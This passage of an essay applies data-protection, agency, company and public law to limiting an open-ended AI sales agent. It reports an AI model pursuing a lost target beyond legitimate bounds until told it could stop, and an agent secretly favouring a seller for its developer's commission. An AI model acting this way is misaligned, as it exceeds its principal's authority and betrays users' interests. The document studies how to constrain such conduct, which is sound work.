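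The claim that strict data minimisation is no longer feasible also goes too far. Agents could complete every task in the PrivacyPeek tests with only the data that task required. The law does fit open-ended aims poorly, because a controller that can only say "increase sales" has not specified much. Agents with narrower tasks, such as booking a hotel, fit the law reasonably well.

### Approving the work in stages

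If the open-ended aim is the problem, the owner can divide it into stages and approve a specific purpose for each. Kochar and colleagues propose a similar legal standard, under which necessity depends on a bounded task the user has authorised, and any departure from it needs the user's informed consent. The law already has a partial model in long medical studies, where Becker and colleagues want researchers to tell participants about each research question as it becomes definite.

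The shop's quarter might begin like this:

| Stage | Purpose | Access | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Investigate | Find out why repeat orders have fallen | Monthly sales totals, and complaints with names removed | The agent delivers three proposals |
| 2. Prepare | Draft an offer to customers who have not ordered for six months and have agreed to receive offers | Product pages and the number of such customers | The owner approves the text, discount and recipients |
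| 3. Carry out | Send the approved offer once | The approved addresses and a 10% discount code | The offer expires |
| 4. Measure | Find out whether the offer worked | Totals of orders that used the code | The agent reports the result |

This restores much of the limit that the broad aim removed. Staff messages have no clear link to drafting an offer. The offer has a fixed size, so the agent cannot justify more intrusive methods by aiming for more. The owner, not the agent, approves each new description of the purpose, and the only irreversible action comes after an approval.

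Sapien automates part of this by extending its policy after the agent fetches a to-do list. This suits a user who has already written the list. The shop's owner has not written one, so the agent would write it and thereby set its own permissions for the next stage, unless the owner reviewed the list.

#### What the owner gives up

The owner delegated the work to save time and to get ideas they would not have had themselves, and approvals reduce both benefits. If the agent runs five campaigns in the quarter and each needs three ten-minute approvals, the owner spends two and a half hours on approvals. Approving 200 small actions a week at one minute each would instead take about 43 hours over the 13 weeks, and the owner might find it easier to hire an assistant.

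Delay can take up the owner's time and also make an agent miss opportunities, such as when a rival runs out of saucepans on a Saturday and the agent has to wait until Monday to act. Separate stages may also prevent useful discoveries. An agent that sees only monthly totals will not notice that one loyal customer is buying for a restaurant and might want a wholesale account.

Developers face the same trade-off when they train models. Anthropic made two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the company's most serious incident. One had some early training designed to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The other did not, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the boundary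 training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

A stage must also allow the agent to fail. When Anthropic replayed one incident and told the model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment was broken, the model ended the task every time within four turns of losing its original target. The shop's agent should also be able to report that it found no good way to increase sales, so that it doesn't treat an approved stage as another target it must meet by any means.

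For the shop, asking the owner for a few approvals per campaign seems worthwhile, but asking for approval of every action does not. Within a stage, the agent could act alone if the action is cheap, easy to reverse and affects nobody outside the shop. The owner could also approve some opportunities in advance, such as spending up to €50 a day to advertise any product that a rival has sold out of. A stage is probably small enough when the owner can name several tempting actions that it excludes.

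Approving a task in stages does not give the agent authority that the owner lacks. The owner's approval does not make price-fixing lawful or show that customers would accept a new use of their emails. Staged approval also depends on the owner reading what the agent proposes. An owner who approves "take whatever steps the sales data suggest" as the second stage has given the agent another open-ended task.

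## How other areas of law limit a broad mandate

Purpose tests barely restrict an agent whose task is as broad as increasing a shop's sales. Employers, shareholders and legislators gave equally broad mandates long before data protection law existed, and courts had to decide how far those mandates went. In agency law, courts consider what the person acting could reasonably believe the principal wanted, and whose interests that person served. English company law long tried to confine companies to a written list of purposes, called objects. Trustees, directors and public authorities must also use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given.

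### What the principal would reasonably want

Agency law covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as a company's buyer or a client's lawyer. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of the American law, an agent has express authority for acts that the principal's words describe, and implied authority for acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, cites a case in which the court held that authority to recruit workers for a chicken-processing plant in a remote area included authority to deal with the workers' housing and transport.

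The agent must actually believe that the principal has consented to the act, and the belief must be reasonable given what the agent knows at the time. Suppose an assistant learns at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. Three delivery services cost $150, $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably has authority to choose the most expensive, because the principal stressed the urgency and gave no other direction. Under a necessity test, it would also matter whether the $75 service was just as likely to arrive on time.

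*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies agency law to a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify the platform, the customers or the kinds of transaction. Under the Restatement, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask. Kolt therefore describes authority as a continuing process of interpretation rather than a fixed mandate.

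This helps answer whether the shop's agent may borrow money for more stock, which the purpose tests left open. A reasonable shop manager would probably assume that the owner accepts 30 days' credit from a regular supplier but not a bank loan worth half a year's revenue, even though both would serve sales equally well. Agency law is less helpful when the owner really has given the agent wide discretion, because a principal who later regrets doing so is still bound by the agent's reasonable acts.

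### Loyalty

Agents also owe their principal a duty of loyalty, which means they must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. They may not make a personal profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. Kolt explains that the principal therefore does not have to list every forbidden act. An agent may not exploit a gap in the instructions for its own benefit or a third party's.

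In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. It might have chosen the first shop because its training favoured sellers who oppose animal cruelty, or because its developer receives a commission. The purchase is what the user asked for and well within the budget, so it would pass a test of fit. Under the duty of loyalty, the developer's commission is a conflict of interest that the agent should disclose or avoid.

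To apply this duty, one must first know whose agent the software is. OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models put the deploying company's instructions ahead of the user's. In one example, a shop's assistant declines to help a customer buy a competitor's product. Desai and Riedl conclude that such an assistant would legally be the shop's agent, not the customer's.

The duty of loyalty partly overlaps with purpose limitation. It would forbid a company from training a model on a user's private messages without the user's consent, because the company would be using the user's confidential information for its own purposes. But the agent owes no such duty to the user's friends, who wrote many of the messages.

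### Doubts about applying agency law to software

Desai and Riedl do not think courts should simply treat AI agents as legal agents. Agency depends on mutual consent, which software cannot give, and on penalties that do not deter a program. A human who exceeds their authority may lose pay, owe damages or become personally liable for a contract. Desai and Riedl instead use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, partly through other software. For example, a seller's website can refuse an order unless the buyer's identity and payment have been confirmed.

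Another concern is that companies could use the idea of a software agent to avoid responsibility. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024.

Kolt is more willing to borrow from agency law but doubts that its usual methods of control will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Kolt adds that researchers cannot yet reliably determine what an AI agent "knows". This weakens the part of the authority test that depends on the agent's own belief. The other part is easier to apply to AI agents, because a checker can assess what a competent person with the same information would have believed without relying on the model's self-reports.

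### Objects clauses

A company is a general-purpose actor, since it can in principle run a railway, lend money or sell saucepans. From the 1850s, English law required each company to state its objects in a public document called the memorandum. This was meant to protect shareholders and creditors by letting them see what the company would do with their money. Anything outside the objects was *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers".

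In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875), the company's objects were to make, sell and hire out railway carriages and equipment, and to work as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors agreed to finance the building of a railway in Belgium. The House of Lords held that the contract was void and that even the shareholders' unanimous consent could not have made it valid. The words "general contractors" did not cover it, because the Lords read them as referring to the kinds of contract that mechanical engineers usually make. A broad reading would have allowed the company to make any contract at all.

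Five years later, in *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway*, the House of Lords accepted that a company could also do whatever was fairly incidental to its objects. This resembles an agent's implied authority. But companies did not want to depend on a judge's view of what was incidental, and they needed a court's approval to change their objects, so their lawyers began to list every business a company might enter.

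*Cotman v Brougham* (1918) concerned a rubber company that had agreed to underwrite shares in an oil company, meaning that it promised to buy any shares nobody else took. Its memorandum contained a long list of objects, followed by a clause stating that none was subordinate to the others. The House of Lords held that the company had the power to underwrite the shares. According to a summary by the legal database Casemine, Lord Parker rejected the idea that the court should first identify the company's main object. Two other judges disliked such lists because they prevented shareholders and outsiders from learning what a company really did, but thought that only Parliament could change the law.

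The clause in *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966) went further by allowing a housebuilder to carry on any other business its directors thought would be advantageous alongside its existing ones. The company introduced another developer to a source of finance, and the developer refused to pay the agreed fee, arguing that the deal was ultra vires. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the directors' honest opinion was enough, even if mistaken. The company's limit therefore depended on the judgement of the directors it was supposed to restrict, much as an agent's limit depends on the agent's own judgement when it writes its own subgoals.

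#### Why Parliament gave up on them

By then, objects clauses gave shareholders little protection but could harm outsiders. The Cohen Committee's *Report of the Committee on Company Law Amendment* (1945) gave the example of a company that starts a taxi service without the power to do so. The people who sold it the taxis, and even the drivers, might have no legal right to payment. The committee called the ultra vires doctrine "an illusory protection for the shareholders" and recommended giving every company the powers of a natural person in its dealings with outsiders.

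In 1948 Parliament adopted only part of this advice, letting shareholders change a company's objects without going to court. According to *Company law reform in Hong Kong*, it did not abolish ultra vires because the Board of Trade, the responsible government department, foresaw serious difficulties. The next major change came when the United Kingdom joined the European Economic Community. Estates Gazette explains that a European directive required protection for outsiders, so a 1972 Act let anyone who dealt with a company in good faith enforce a transaction its directors had decided on.

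Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles (its internal rules) restrict them. A contract with an outsider that breaches such a restriction is no longer void for lack of capacity. The restriction mainly gives the company a claim against directors who ignored it.

Software that restricts an AI agent can avoid the harm to outsiders because it blocks an order before the supplier delivers anything. The pressure to broaden the limits is harder to avoid. An owner whose agent keeps stopping has the same reason as a Victorian company to add permissions, and eventually to write "anything that helps the shop". A long list of permissions may give the owner a false sense of control.

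### Powers used for an improper purpose

An act can fall within the wording of a power and still abuse it. In public law, which governs what public authorities may do, the House of Lords applied this rule in *Porter v Magill* (2001). Leaders of Westminster City Council had used its power to sell council homes as a way to bring more of their party's likely supporters into marginal wards. The Lords held that the council could sell homes, but not for electoral advantage.

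Company directors have a similar duty under the Companies Act 2006 to "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred". The leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015). JKX believed that two investors, who together held 39% of its shares, were trying to gain control of it cheaply. It sent them notices asking about their interests in the shares and any agreements between them. Its articles allowed the directors to suspend a shareholder's voting rights if they had reasonable cause to believe that the answers were false. The directors suspended the investors' voting rights shortly before an annual meeting at which the two were expected to oppose the board's resolutions.

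The trial judge found that the directors had reasonable cause for their suspicion and honestly wanted to help the company, but that most of them had suspended the votes mainly to get the resolutions passed. The Supreme Court held that this was an improper purpose. Langford and Ramsay explain in *The Proper Purpose Rule as a Constraint on Directors' Autonomy* that the power had three related purposes, which did not include influencing a vote: to make shareholders supply information, to protect the company from making decisions without it, and to punish a failure to supply it.

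The articles did not state these purposes, so the UK Supreme Court inferred them from the wording, its effect and the business context. For example, the restrictions ended automatically seven days after the shareholder supplied the information, which suggested that the power was meant for obtaining that information.

#### Broad words and mixed motives

Even the broadest wording does not remove this limit. The Privy Council's 2022 decision in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* concerned a Bermuda trust that two brothers had set up for their children and later descendants. The trustee had "absolute and unfettered" discretion to add or exclude "any person" as a beneficiary. It excluded the whole family and added another trust, from which the family could not benefit, so that it could transfer all the assets to that trust.

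The Privy Council accepted that the wording of the power covered what the trustee had done, but held that the power was meant to serve the family, for example by letting the trustee add a beneficiary's spouse or stepchild. The trustee had followed what it believed were the founders' current views, but the purpose had to be judged as of the date of the trust deed. Similarly, data protection law does not let a controller rewrite its original purpose later.

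Many decisions have both proper and improper purposes. In *Eclairs*, two of the five judges would have upheld a decision if the directors would have made it anyway, without the improper purpose. The other three left the question open. The answer could have changed the result, since the trial judge thought the directors would almost certainly have suspended the votes anyway for proper reasons, but JKX had not argued this in time. Public law is stricter, and a court may set a decision aside because an irrelevant consideration materially influenced it.

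Courts do not have to accept what directors say about their motives. In *Howard Smith v Ampol* (1974), directors said they had issued new shares because the company needed money. The need was real but not yet critical, and the company normally borrowed instead. The courts concluded that the main purpose was to turn the majority shareholders into a minority. A program that checks an AI agent could use similar evidence. If the agent says it needs a customer's full order history to answer a question about delivery, the program can compare that claim with how agents normally answer such questions.

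### Which limits survive an open-ended task?

The four approaches react differently when the mandate is very broad:

| Approach | Effect of a broad mandate | Whom it mainly protects | Least intrusive means required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Authority widens, but loyalty does not weaken | The principal, and outsiders who make contracts with the agent | No |
| Objects clauses | Almost no limit remains | Shareholders and creditors, in theory | No |
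| Improper purpose | Each power keeps its own limit | Shareholders, beneficiaries or the public | Not by this rule alone |
| Purpose limitation, with data minimisation | The link to the purpose excludes little | Data subjects | Yes |

The rule against improper purposes seems to limit a broad mandate best, because it does not rely on the overall goal. The directors of JKX were pursuing the company's interests as they saw them, but the court still set aside their decision. Suppose the shop's owner lets the agent issue refunds to settle complaints, and the agent offers them to satisfied customers in return for five-star reviews. This may well increase sales, but it is not what the refund power is for.

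A developer could therefore record a purpose for each tool and each collection of data, as well as for the task. This is also closer to how purpose limitation works in data protection law, where an address collected for a delivery keeps that purpose whatever the company's wider goals. The method is weaker for tools such as a web browser, which people use for almost anything. It also fails if the owner records every purpose as something as broad as "increasing sales".

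Agency law adds to this rule a test of reasonable belief, which helps decide how much the agent may commit the owner to, and a duty of loyalty, which deals with a developer's hidden interests. Objects clauses in company law add little except a warning about long lists of purposes.

None of the three gives much protection to people who have no dealings with the agent and gave it no power. Agency law, for example, protects a supplier that reasonably relies on an agent's apparent authority, but not a customer whose old emails the agent reads. If the owner expressly gives the agent access to ten years of customer complaints for market research, reading them all is within its authority, loyal to the owner and a proper use of the access. But some customers may have mentioned an illness to explain a late return. Purpose limitation requires checking whether they would have expected this use of their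 messages, and data minimisation requires checking whether the agent could learn as much from complaints with the names and medical details removed.
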